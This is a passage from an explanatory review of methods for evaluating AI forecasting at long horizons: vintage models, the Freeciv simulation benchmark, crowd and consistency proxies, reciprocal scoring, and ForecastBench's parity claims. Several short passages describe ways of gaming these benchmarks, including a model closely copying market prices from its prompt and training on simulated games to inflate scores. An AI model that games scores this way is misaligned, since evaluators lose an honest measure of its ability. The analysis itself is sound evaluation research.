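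Other replay benchmarks differ in whether agents can search the live web. *FutureSim* (2026) moves agents through 88 days of news, with 7.4 million articles from 141 sources. It blocks access to the live web because its developers found faults in a search service's date filter. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) argues that agents limited to a fixed collection can find only what its creators chose to save, so it lets agents search both an archive and the live web, with a date limit on each. This gives agents more to find, but leaks in live search make the date limit harder to enforce.

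### Models trained only on old text

A model trained only on text from 2010 or earlier cannot have memorized the outcome of an event in 2020. In his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans proposes training models on text up to a chosen year and then testing them on what happened afterward. The easiest case he gives is a model whose training text ends in 2019. By December 2026, almost seven years would have passed since that cutoff, long enough to test five-year questions. To test ten-year questions by the same date, the cutoff must fall before December 2016, and for 25-year questions like those in Tetlock's study, before December 2001.

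Evans suggests testing a model on the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. The model would receive the evidence as it accumulated and forecast the next six months, which many human forecasters did badly. It would not have to foresee the pandemic itself.

Training such a model is difficult. Evans estimates that a modern one might need 50 trillion words and more than $200 million. Scientific papers, statistics and encyclopedias survive from earlier decades, but there is far less everyday text. A modern model could paraphrase the old documents to make up the volume, but it might introduce later knowledge. Evans suggests first training a weaker model on clean old text and using that to write the paraphrases.

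Economists have trained series of models with a different cutoff for each year, but according to Eliseev and Seleznev, all the ones they know of are several orders of magnitude smaller than modern models.

The 2026 model talkie is a more recent attempt at a vintage model. Its developers built it partly as an experiment in forecasting, according to *The Archive is Not a Toy*, an article on the Canadian history website Active History. The article criticizes them for claiming predictive ability without publishing the evidence others would need to repeat the experiment. It adds that the version suited to serious research requires computing power that many people can't access. If the criticism is right, outsiders cannot yet use talkie's results to judge how accuracy changes with horizon.

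Merrill and colleagues found that accuracy can change with horizon quite differently in weaker and stronger models. Even well-documented results from a small vintage model would therefore be weak evidence about a modern model's long-range skill.

Scarce data also make a model's errors hard to interpret. If a model with a 1900 cutoff misjudges the 1920s, it may reason badly, or it may lack facts that any engineer or banker of the time knew but did not write down. Comparing it with forecasters of the period would help tell these explanations apart, but few of them recorded probabilities.

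Evans notes that people preserve old documents partly because of what later turned out to matter, so even a clean archive contains some hints of the future. Question choice can also give a vintage model clues, because evaluators writing questions about the 1930s know which events became important.

A single vintage model also has only one cutoff. Without newer documents, it makes all its forecasts from that date, so one war or depression can decide the outcomes of most of them. Evans proposes getting several cutoffs more cheaply by training a model on text up to a given year, saving a copy, and continuing training on later text. Copies with cutoffs at the end of 1995, 2005 and 2015 would give three separate ten-year tests by the end of 2025.

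Three copies of one model still could not show whether the best short-range forecasters are also the best long-range ones, because that requires many different models with the same cutoff. At Evans' estimate of $200 million each, thirty full-size models would cost $6 billion. Researchers could afford thirty small ones, but would then have to assume that short- and long-range skill are related in the same way in models thousands of times larger.

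## Can simulated worlds, crowd forecasts or consistency checks stand in for outcomes?

Researchers have tried four substitutes for real outcomes: events in a simulated world, the later opinion of a crowd, the logical consistency of a model's forecasts, and the forecasts of another skilled group. A score computed from any of these is a proxy score. Researchers can get proxy scores within hours or days, even for questions about the distant future, where backtesting runs out of usable dates. Paleka and colleagues call live evaluation the gold standard, so a proxy is only useful if it ranks forecasters roughly as scoring on real outcomes would. So far, the evidence that any proxy does this comes from questions with horizons of about a year at most.

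### Simulated worlds

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game modeled on Civilization, in place of the real world. Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models made worse long-range numerical forecasts in these same game worlds.

Rule-based programs play a game in which several civilizations compete for territory. The forecaster receives a report on the game at turn 60, with about 300 lines of tables and six maps, covering each civilization's cities, technologies, money, army and history. In one world, a civilization called Komi has 19 cities at turn 60. One question asks how many it will have at turn 240, and another asks whether it will have more than 25. The software has already played the later turns, so it can score the answers immediately.

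The benchmark has 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 numerical ones, drawn from 11 worlds and seven horizons between 30 and 210 turns. Lee and colleagues report detailed results for nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models' mean Brier score was 0.205 at 30 turns, peaked at 0.287 at 150 turns and was 0.264 at 210 turns. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the models did worse than that baseline, on average, at 150 and 210 turns.

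Lee and colleagues scored numerical questions with the continuous ranked probability score, divided by a fixed range for each type of quantity (40 cities, 60 technologies or 2,000 gold). This error rose at every step, from 0.134 at 30 turns to 0.639 at 210. Some of the increase probably comes from the fixed range, because treasuries tend to grow during a game and the same percentage miss produces a larger error on a larger treasury.

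When Lee and colleagues asked about facts already in the turn-60 report, all nine models had Brier scores below 0.032. Their errors on later turns therefore came mostly from forecasting, not from misreading the reports.

#### Do the rankings match real ones?

Lee and colleagues compared the yes-or-no rankings with two outside measures, ForecastBench's dataset questions and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general capability. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the two rankings are identical.

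| Turns ahead | With ForecastBench dataset scores (30 models) | With the Epoch Capabilities Index (31 models) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 90 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 120 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 150 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 180 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 210 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| All horizons | 0.43 | 0.48 |

Agreement with ForecastBench is good at 30 turns, weak in the middle and moderate at the end. The correlations at 90, 120 and 150 turns are not statistically significant. With 30 models, the overall correlation of 0.43 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.7.

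Most of the overall agreement could come from general capability. Across 23 models, ForecastBench scores have a correlation of 0.68 with the capabilities index. If the game and ForecastBench had only general capability in common, their correlation would be about 0.48 × 0.68 = 0.33. The game therefore adds only a little to what the index already predicts, and the index is the better predictor of a model's place on ForecastBench. The game adds more at 30 turns, where the same calculation gives 0.43 and the actual correlation is 0.63.

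These correlations can't show that the game measures long-range skill, because ForecastBench's resolved dataset questions have horizons of a year or less, and most are much shorter. The 0.48 correlation at 210 turns is therefore between long-range forecasts in a game and short-range forecasts in the real world. A turn also doesn't correspond to any number of days, so nobody can say whether 210 turns is more like a month or a decade.

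#### What a simulation can do that the world cannot

Having only 11 worlds is a weakness. Each world supplies about 420 yes-or-no questions, and one war can settle many of them. If questions from the same world had the correlation of 0.1 used earlier, all 4,655 would be worth about 108 independent questions, enough to detect a gap of about 0.04 in Brier score. The true loss of information may be smaller because several civilizations share each world. Lee and colleagues could use more computing to generate more worlds, whereas evaluators who use real events have to wait for new causes to arise.

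They also suggest replaying the same world many times with different random numbers and scoring forecasts against how often the event happens. With one playthrough, someone who correctly gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.49 if it doesn't happen. With 100 playthroughs, the observed frequency would usually fall within about nine percentage points of 70%, so the forecaster would score close to zero. This would remove most of the luck that makes rankings based on real events need hundreds of questions.

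A simulation can also answer "what if" questions. Lee and colleagues copied saved games, changed one thing (a civilization's government became a republic, or its treasury gained 500 gold) and continued play. All nine models forecast the altered worlds better when told about the change, with average gains between 0.013 and 0.062, but the forecasts could still be poor. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.360 on the republic questions and 0.169 on the unaltered ones, where lower is better. It scored 0.165 when the questions included a conditional clause that changed nothing, so the conditional wording doesn't explain the worse score.

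Simulated worlds also make rare disasters easier to study. Models estimated a 10th percentile for each treasury, which the outcome should fall below 10% of the time. At 180 and 210 turns, it did so about half the time. An evaluator using real data might need decades to see enough collapses to measure this.

#### Limits of the game

Nobody has shown that people who forecast well in the real world also forecast well in Freeciv. In a pilot, ten members of the general public answered 24 numerical questions. Their average forecast had an error of 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 from spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. Lee and colleagues treat the pilot only as a sign that people can do the task.

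The Freeciv benchmark is meant to complement real-world tests. Its worlds are simplified, its rules never change, and its players follow fixed rules, so skill at predicting them may not carry over to human opponents who adapt. The models also receive all their evidence in one report, so the benchmark doesn't test whether they can find information. Because anyone can generate Freeciv games, a developer could train a model on thousands of them and raise its score without improving its forecasts of anything else.

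### Scoring open questions against the crowd

People keep forecasting a market question until it resolves, so a current estimate of the answer is always available. Karger and colleagues used these estimates in the 2024 design of ForecastBench. Every night, the software scored each open market question by the squared difference between the model's forecast and the platform's crowd forecast from the day before. Once the question resolved, the real outcome replaced the crowd forecast. The researchers reasoned that crowd forecasts move toward the truth as the resolution date approaches.

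Under one condition, this shortcut works very well. Let f be the model's forecast, c the crowd's later forecast and o the outcome. If c is the best estimate anyone could make at the time of scoring, the model's expected Brier score is

E[(f − o)²] = (f − c)² + c(1 − c)

Because the second term is the same for every forecaster, the average gap in score between two forecasters is the same whether the evaluator scores them against the crowd or against the outcome.

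Using the crowd's forecasts in place of missing outcomes would also correct the bias from questions that settle early. In the earlier example of 100 questions, forecaster A gives every event a 20% chance and forecaster B gives each 60%. After three months, five events have happened, and 15 of the other 95 still will. On the five resolved questions alone, B is far ahead. Suppose the crowd correctly gives each open question a chance of 15/95, or about 16%. Scoring all 100 questions then gives A 0.034 and B 0.194. A is ahead by 0.16, the same gap as at the end of the year.

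Crowd forecasts are also less noisy than outcomes. A yes-or-no outcome with a 50% probability has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. If the crowd's later forecast has a standard deviation of 10 points, the evaluator needs a twenty-fifth as many questions to detect the same gap. For a gap of 0.02, that is about 18 questions instead of 440.

#### When the crowd is wrong

All of this depends on the crowd knowing at least as much as the forecasters it grades. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, but the crowd's forecast stays at 30% until the question resolves. One forecaster copies the crowd and another correctly says 60%.

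| Forecast | Score against the crowd | Expected score against the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (copied) | 0 | 0.33 |
| 60% (correct) | 0.09 | 0.24 |

A forecaster that copies the crowd gets a perfect score until the last day and then loses. Matching the crowd's later forecast gives the best possible score, so a forecaster who knows more than the crowd scores worse unless the crowd later agrees. This proxy caps measured skill at the crowd's level, so evaluators can use it to identify models that are worse than the crowd but not the first one that is better.

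Some evidence suggests that AI forecasts contain information missing from market prices. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the technical report on the system of that name, compared the system with prices on actively traded prediction markets. The system was less accurate than the market, but combining the two was more accurate than using the market alone. The system's disagreements with the price therefore contained useful information, which a score based on distance from the price would have counted as error.

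Copying the crowd forecast works best right after the forecast date, when the market price has hardly moved. The 2024 rules made this especially easy. If a model gave no forecast on a market question, Karger and colleagues filled in the crowd forecast from the day forecasts were due, to remove any advantage from scraping the market sites. But this meant that a model that skipped the question would have received an almost perfect score on it for the first few nights.

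Long horizons make the problem worse. The crowd will learn a good deal in the month before an election, but it may learn very little in the first year of forecasting whether a human will land on Mars by 2040. In that case, the score would mostly measure agreement with current opinion. Traders also have less reason to correct a wrong price if their money will be tied up for years.

#### ForecastBench now

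ForecastBench appears to have dropped this method from its main leaderboard, though Karger and colleagues still described it in their 2025 conference presentation. In August 2026, Dominus reproduced the superforecasters' published market score of 75.6 (higher is better) from their 57 resolved questions alone, which suggests that open questions no longer count.

On each resolved question, the difficulty adjustment subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. A forecaster who submitted the market price from the day forecasts were due would score zero, and one who beat the market would score below zero.

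Forecasters on the main leaderboard get a price that is ten days old. Dominus calculates that submitting it unchanged would still score 70.9, which matches or beats 204 of the 273 entries. ForecastBench also ran its own models with and without the price. Their median score was 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%.

Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices in its prompt. Half of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price, and 26 of 122 matched it exactly. On open questions under the 2024 rules, following the price this closely would have been nearly the best possible strategy.

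Dominus warns that a forecast close to the market price wasn't necessarily copied from it, since a good independent forecast may land there too. The superforecasters also saw the price, and some referred to it when explaining their forecasts. To measure independent judgment, an evaluator has to withhold the price and stop models from finding it on the web.

### Consistency checks

A third kind of proxy tests whether a model's forecasts on related questions can all be right at once, without needing an outcome or a crowd. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These forecasts can't both be right, because anyone who wins by at least 5% has also won by at least 1%, so the second probability can't be higher than the first.

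A trader could turn the contradiction into a certain profit. Suppose the model will buy or sell tickets at its own probabilities, and each ticket pays $1 if its event happens. The trader sells the model a ticket on a win by 5% or more for 50 cents, buys a ticket on a win by 1% or more for 40 cents, and keeps 10 cents. If the candidate wins by 5% or more, both tickets pay and the payments cancel. If the candidate loses or wins by less than 1%, neither ticket pays. If the margin falls in between, only the trader's ticket pays, for a profit of $1.10.

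Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure a model's inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee when trading against it. The model acts as an automated market maker, whose prices move as the trader buys and sells. If the model gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, the guaranteed profit is about 0.01. If it gives them 89% and 1%, the sum is again 10 percentage points away from 100%, but the profit is about 0.057, because an error near 0 or 1 is more serious. They count any profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check.

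#### Ten checks

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. They used two sets of questions, one from Metaculus and Manifold and the other written by software from news articles. For each set, they calculated the correlation between a forecaster's inconsistency and its Brier score. A high positive correlation means the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. P and Q in the table stand for events.

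| Check | What consistency requires | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and "not P" add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is no more likely than Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And–or | P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | "P and Q" stays within the limits that P and Q set | 0.68 | 0.54 |
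| Or | "P or Q" stays within the limits that P and Q set | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P times "Q if P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for a chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P equals the weighted average of "P if Q" and "P if not Q" | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

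The two conditional checks correlated best with accuracy on both sets of questions. On news questions, some of the other checks were uninformative about accuracy or correlated with it in the wrong direction. A second measure of inconsistency, based on how far the forecasts were from those of a simulated consistent forecaster, had higher overall correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

The conditional checks may have done well because a forecaster cannot pass them by answering 50% to every question. Paleka and colleagues point out that such a forecaster passes the negation, paraphrase, expected-evidence, consequence, "and–or", "and" and "or" checks, and fails only the "but" check and the two conditional ones. For example, one conditional check requires the probability of P times the probability of Q given P to equal the probability of "P and Q", but this forecaster's answers give 25% and 50%. Passing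 the conditional checks requires some idea of how events are related, which is also useful for forecasting.

The correlations probably overstate how well consistency checks predict accuracy. With ten checks, two sets of questions and two measures, some of the 40 results would look good by chance, although the conditional checks held up on both sets. Good models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate for the same reasons. Paleka and colleagues therefore correlated the same Brier scores with results on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models. The correlations were 0.55 on platform questions and 0.38 on news questions, only slightly lower than the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks together. The team also left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, because including them would have unfairly helped its case.

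#### Using the checks for distant events

Measuring consistency takes the same time whether an event is a week or a decade away. Paleka and colleagues also see it as a way to test kinds of question for which no suitable past events exist, as was the case with pandemics before 2020. To show how this could work, they wrote 900 questions resolving by or in 2028 and combined them into 3,000 checks.

Those 2028 questions can't yet show whether consistency predicts accuracy at long range, because most of the outcomes are still unknown. All the correlations in the table come from questions that resolved between May and August 2024. Paleka and colleagues only hypothesize that the relationship extends to longer horizons and smarter forecasters.

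Their results show that even reasoning models made inconsistent forecasts. OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks on platform questions. A checker can find such failures without knowing how the questions resolve, and they are a good reason to doubt the forecasts.

#### Consistent and wrong

Consistency checks compare a forecaster's beliefs only with one another, so a forecast can pass every check and still be wrong. Someone convinced that a world war will begin next year, who works out the effects on trade, elections and oil prices without contradicting themselves, would pass all ten.

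Paleka and colleagues tried to improve a model's forecasts by making them consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o mini several related questions, found contradictions in the answers and adjusted the probabilities until a trader could no longer profit from the contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but they didn't reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other checks. If developers trained models to pass the checks, consistency would become a worse guide to accuracy.

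A later paper, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by using the reasoning behind the forecasts. GPT-5.1 searched for news and forecast each ForecastBench question along with several variants written by another model, such as its opposite and versions with higher or lower thresholds. The researchers then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts and their reasoning and revise the forecasts together. On 243 market questions and 1,344 dataset questions from rounds between May and July 2026, the average Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138, and violations of the three rules the researchers measured fell by 82–90%.

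The paper's comparison with simpler methods matters more to anyone who wants to use consistency as a proxy. The table shows changes from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Alternatives that don't add up to 100% | Thresholds in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
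| Nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Standard recalibration (Platt scaling) | +1.7% | +28% | +5% |
| Language model without the special training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Ranking the methods in the table by consistency alone would have put the least accurate one joint first, ahead of the most accurate. The trained model's improvement came mainly from pooling evidence. When the researchers removed the written reasoning from its input, its improvement in Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%.

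Removing a contradiction between forecasts helps only a little. A forecaster might give a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, which is impossible because the second outcome includes the first. The nearest consistent pair is 45% and 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, this correction improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the correction makes it worse. The pair's total squared error still falls in that case, from 0.04 to 0.025, because the true probabilities are always consistent and the correction moves the pair toward them. But finding out which forecast was wrong requires looking at the evidence.

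### Predicting other forecasters

The fourth proxy scores people by how well they predict another group of skilled forecasters. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Reciprocal Scoring* for questions that nobody will be able to settle for decades, or ever. The organizer recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate. Each person forecasts the other group's median answer and receives a prize that depends on the squared error of that forecast. The organizer can pay out as soon as both groups have answered.

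The method relies on each person expecting the others to do careful work. If the other group is trying to find the truth, a forecaster's best guess about its median is usually their own best guess about the truth. But people can also settle on an answer that takes no work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize if they all give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. All three could say zero without doing any research, and none would gain by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that one of the three will always do the research, the other two can win only by doing it as well.

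The method can fail in other ways. A forecaster who has information that the other group lacks would score better by ignoring it. To reduce this risk, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. Friends in different groups could coordinate their answers, so the organizer has to keep the groups anonymous. If a forecaster thinks the other group is biased, the prize rewards predicting the bias.

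#### The 2021 experiment

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions that would resolve on 30 June, less than four weeks later. The topics included COVID-19 cases, the weather, the stock market and oil prices. After exclusions, 1,284 people recruited online each gave five estimates per question, from a low value to a high one. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. They told one group that $100 prizes would go to the people closest to the real outcomes, and another that the prizes would go to the people closest to the estimates of a panel of superforecasters. The third group's prizes were random. Seventeen superforecasters also answered the questions.

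The table gives each group's median error, measured relative to the average of the people with random prizes. Lower numbers are better.

| Group | People | Error of the middle estimate | Error of all five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching the outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

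On the middle estimate, people who tried to match the superforecasters did as well as people who tried to match the outcomes (p = 0.40), and both groups did better than people with no incentive to be accurate. Across all five estimates, the group matching superforecasters did slightly worse than the group matching outcomes (p = 0.03). The two groups spent about the same time on the survey, so their prizes seem to have motivated them about equally.

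For an evaluator, this is weaker support than it seems. The experiment compared groups to test whether a reciprocal prize makes people forecast carefully. A benchmark instead needs the individuals with the best reciprocal scores to have the best Brier scores too. Because the questions resolved within a month, the experiment also provides no evidence about forecasts ten years ahead.

In a second study, two teams of 12 experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 11 government policies and two combinations of them. The teams' answers converged, and Karger and colleagues judge that the resulting policy ranking holds up well in hindsight. Nobody can score it properly, because deaths under policies the government didn't adopt can't be observed. In 2022, Karger and colleagues recommended the method for long-range questions and existential risk, where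 outcomes are scarcest.

#### Would it work for AI systems?

Both 2021 studies tested only people, so they provide little evidence about language models. Two groups of models scoring each other would probably share many mistakes, as the models in the study by Li and colleagues did. Models that make the same mistake would predict each other well and so score well. Copies of one model could agree perfectly without doing any research, like the three people who all answer zero.

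Evaluators could avoid waiting for outcomes by asking models to predict human forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round of superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026. If that round includes ForecastBench's usual horizons, evaluators could ask a new model to predict the superforecasters' median forecasts at three, five and ten years and score its predictions the same day, as long as the model hadn't seen the medians.

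The result would have the same limit as scoring against a crowd, because a model with better judgment than the superforecasters would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. On the AI benchmark questions in the Institute's 2022 tournament, a model that expected faster progress than the superforecasters would have scored badly against their median but well against the outcomes.

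## What can forecasting benchmarks say about the newest models?

When a new model joins a forecasting benchmark, few of its questions have resolved, and it may have answered none of the questions that the human forecasters answered. Benchmarks rank it anyway by estimating how hard each set of questions was. For models without a score yet, evaluators extend the trend in earlier models' scores. These methods show roughly where the best AI systems stand against people on short-range questions, but they are too imprecise to separate a new model from its predecessor, and nobody has tested them beyond a year.

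### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

ForecastBench originally ranked forecasters by ordinary Brier scores, which is fair only if everyone answers the same questions. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues switched to difficulty-adjusted scores, which penalize bad forecasts less on hard questions and reward good forecasts less on easy ones.

For dataset questions, the adjustment uses a two-way fixed effects model. It treats each score as the sum of the forecaster's general accuracy, the question's difficulty and some noise:

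score of forecaster i on question j = aᵢ + gⱼ + error

Software finds the values of a and g that best fit all the scores at once. In the invented example below, an older model answered both rounds, while the superforecasters and a new model answered one each. The scores are average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | – |
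| Older model | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| New model | – | 0.15 |

The new model's raw score is 0.05 worse than the superforecasters'. But the older model scored 0.04 worse in round 2 than in round 1, so the calculation treats round 2 as 0.04 harder. With that adjustment, the new model would have scored 0.11 in round 1, 0.01 behind the superforecasters.

This works only if the older model was equally good in both rounds. Dai and colleagues found that models tend to forecast worse as their knowledge ages. If ageing caused half of the older model's decline, round 2 was only 0.02 harder, and the new model is really 0.03 behind. Ageing therefore makes new models look better than they are. Dominus notes that, to limit the effect, ForecastBench stops using a model to estimate difficulty once it is more than a year past its training cutoff.

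That rule also lengthens the chain of comparisons between the superforecasters and newer models. The superforecasters answered in July 2024, so any model that forecast alongside them drops out by July 2025, and a model that overlapped with that one drops out by July 2026. If language models provide the only link, comparing the superforecasters with a model released in December 2026 requires at least three intermediate models, and therefore at least four successive comparisons. Even GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, shared no questions with the superforecasters, and Bastani and colleagues describe the comparison as fully extrapolated through intermediate models.

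Each comparison adds noise. With 440 independent questions and the standard deviation of 0.15 used earlier, one comparison has a standard error of about 0.007. A chain of four has a standard error of about 0.014, so a gap of 0.02 is 1.4 standard errors instead of 2.8. Restoring the lost precision would take four times as many questions at every step. ForecastBench can reduce the noise by averaging over many models in each round, but the benefit is limited because related models make similar errors.

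### Using the market as the common opponent

Market questions don't need a chain of models, because every question has a market price. ForecastBench subtracts the price's Brier score from the forecaster's. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173. A system that Cassi AI entered in May 2026 had an adjusted score of −0.0220 on entirely different questions.

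This method assumes that beating the market by 0.02 is equally hard on any set of questions. Dominus checked the assumption on 423,396 resolved forecasts and found that it doesn't hold for the average forecaster. When the market's error on a question was 0.10 larger, the average forecaster's error was only about 0.067 larger. If two average forecasters answer different sets of questions, and the market's error is 0.05 on the first set and 0.10 on the second, the forecaster who answered the second set will get an adjusted score about 0.016 better, although the two are equally skilled. That difference is nearly as large as the superforecasters' lead over the market.

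The problem is smaller for strong forecasters, whose results depend less on how uncertain the market is. When Dominus corrected for the mix of questions the superforecasters received, their adjusted score moved only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. Comparisons between superforecasters and the best AI systems are therefore more reliable than comparisons involving weak models.

The method also assumes that markets are as accurate now as in 2024, which nobody seems to have checked. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that developers' AI systems were beating Kalshi and Polymarket. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from Polymarket. If automated traders have made prices more accurate, a system has to be better now than in 2024 to beat the market by the same margin, so the adjustment understates AI progress. An improvement of 0.005 in the market's Brier score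 would be as large as Cassi's lead over the superforecasters.

### Scores from different dates

Even a correct adjusted score can mislead once ForecastBench converts it into the published Brier Index (higher is better). The conversion first adds the average difficulty of all resolved market questions, which changes as more questions resolve. According to Dominus, that average rose by 37% between April and August 2026. Over the same period, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed.

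On April's scale, the best AI score rose by almost six points between April and August, from 75.8 to about 81.5. The published August score was 76.6, so comparing the published scores shows a gain of less than one point. Readers can safely compare a new model with others only by using scores from the same day or the adjusted Brier scores.

### The human baseline from 2024

The superforecasters' leaderboard ranking is based on forecasts that 39 people made once, on 21 July 2024. Good Judgment, which did not help design the study, understands that about eight of them answered each question, working separately and under time pressure. For its own clients, Good Judgment typically assigns each question to at least 16 superforecasters, who work as a team and update their forecasts as news arrives.

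The superforecasters' old forecasts have become less useful for comparison, though they are no less accurate. Comparing newer models with them takes longer chains of adjustment, and developers have had two years to tune their systems to question formats that were new to the superforecasters. People may also forecast better now that they can use AI for research.

As of early December, the Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have published results from its planned autumn 2026 superforecaster round, so the 2024 forecasts remain the reference.

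### The July 2026 announcement and the reply

On 16 July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Cassi AI's system had the best overall score of any AI entry and was the first from a named team to beat the superforecaster median on market questions. The Institute tested the hypothesis that each leading system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's.

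None of these p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but that does not establish a tie. A p-value of 0.14 corresponds to a measured gap of about 1.1 standard errors. If the true gap were that large, a test of this kind would give a significant result less than 30% of the time. The Institute also cautions that the comparison depends on an extrapolation from 2024 that grows less reliable over time, that results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the confidence intervals overlap substantially.

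The announcement was also about systems rather than individual models. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them. Its score is weak evidence of how well a newly released model would forecast alone.

Eight days later, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the AI systems were competing against a fixed set of past forecasts from people working largely alone. Randomized trials in the Good Judgment Project had found that teams of forecasters beat individuals, so a team answering the same questions today would probably do better than the 2024 median. This is a fair objection to the claim that AI matches the best human forecasting, but it matters less to someone whose alternative is asking a few individuals.

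Good Judgment also argued that some market questions are effectively dataset questions. Two of the Institute's examples asked whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record. A forecaster can do fairly well on both using historical statistics, so a lead on market questions is weaker evidence of judgment about unfamiliar events than the Institute suggested. The announcement also didn't address whether the leading systems were copying market prices, as GPT-4.5 had done.

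Good Judgment cited, as outside evidence, a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system matched the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s and the AI had dipped below 90%. Because the cut happened, the superforecasters scored 0 and a forecast of 92% scored 0.0064, a tiny difference on one event. The US central bank schedules eight rate decisions a year, so the test covers too few to separate good forecasters from lucky ones.

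Good Judgment's final piece of evidence was that Metaculus's professionals had led the bots in every quarterly competition "by a large margin." Within six weeks, on 2 September, Metaculus reported that the lead had shrunk to a statistically insignificant 1.25 points in spring.

Metaculus' comparison doesn't need a difficulty adjustment, because its professionals answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. The bots can't copy the professionals' forecasts because they can't see them. The professionals' summer lead of 0.26 points was not significantly different from their spring lead (p = 0.784), according to Wilson. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer.

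ForecastBench and Metaculus both support the conclusion that by mid-2026 the best AI systems were close to the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. Because they used different methods, their agreement makes this conclusion more credible than either result alone. Neither provides much evidence about how AI and people compare at horizons of several years.

### How well trend lines predicted parity

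Evaluators can also fit a line through the scores of the best models so far and extend it into the future. The table compares several projections with the actual results.

| Projection | Made | Projected date | 95% interval | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, dataset questions | October 2025 | June 2026 | November 2025 – April 2027 | AI systems matched superforecasters in May 2026 |
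| ForecastBench, market questions | October 2025 | March 2026 | March 2025 – December 2028 | An AI system first moved ahead on 29 June 2026 |
| ForecastBench, overall | October 2025 | November 2026 | December 2025 – January 2028 | Institute announced likely parity in July 2026 |
| ForecastBench, overall, by Brier score | March 2026 | March 2027 | February 2026 – January 2028 | As above |
| ForecastBench, overall, by Brier Index | March 2026 | May 2027 | April 2026 – May 2028 | As above |
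| Metaculus, models pass the community | February 2026 | By April 2026 | None given | Models were still approaching it in May 2026 |
| Metaculus, models pass professionals | February 2026 | Mid-2027 | None given | Not yet due |

All the ForecastBench intervals included the dates when AI systems reached likely parity, but each overall interval was about two years wide. The central estimates were less useful, because the projected date moved back by four months over a five-month period, and likely parity then arrived eight months before the new date.

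AI systems were projected to match people overall in October, later than on either dataset questions (June) or market questions (March). This may be partly because no single model led on both types. GPT-4.5 was best on market questions and overall, while OpenAI's o3 was best on dataset questions.

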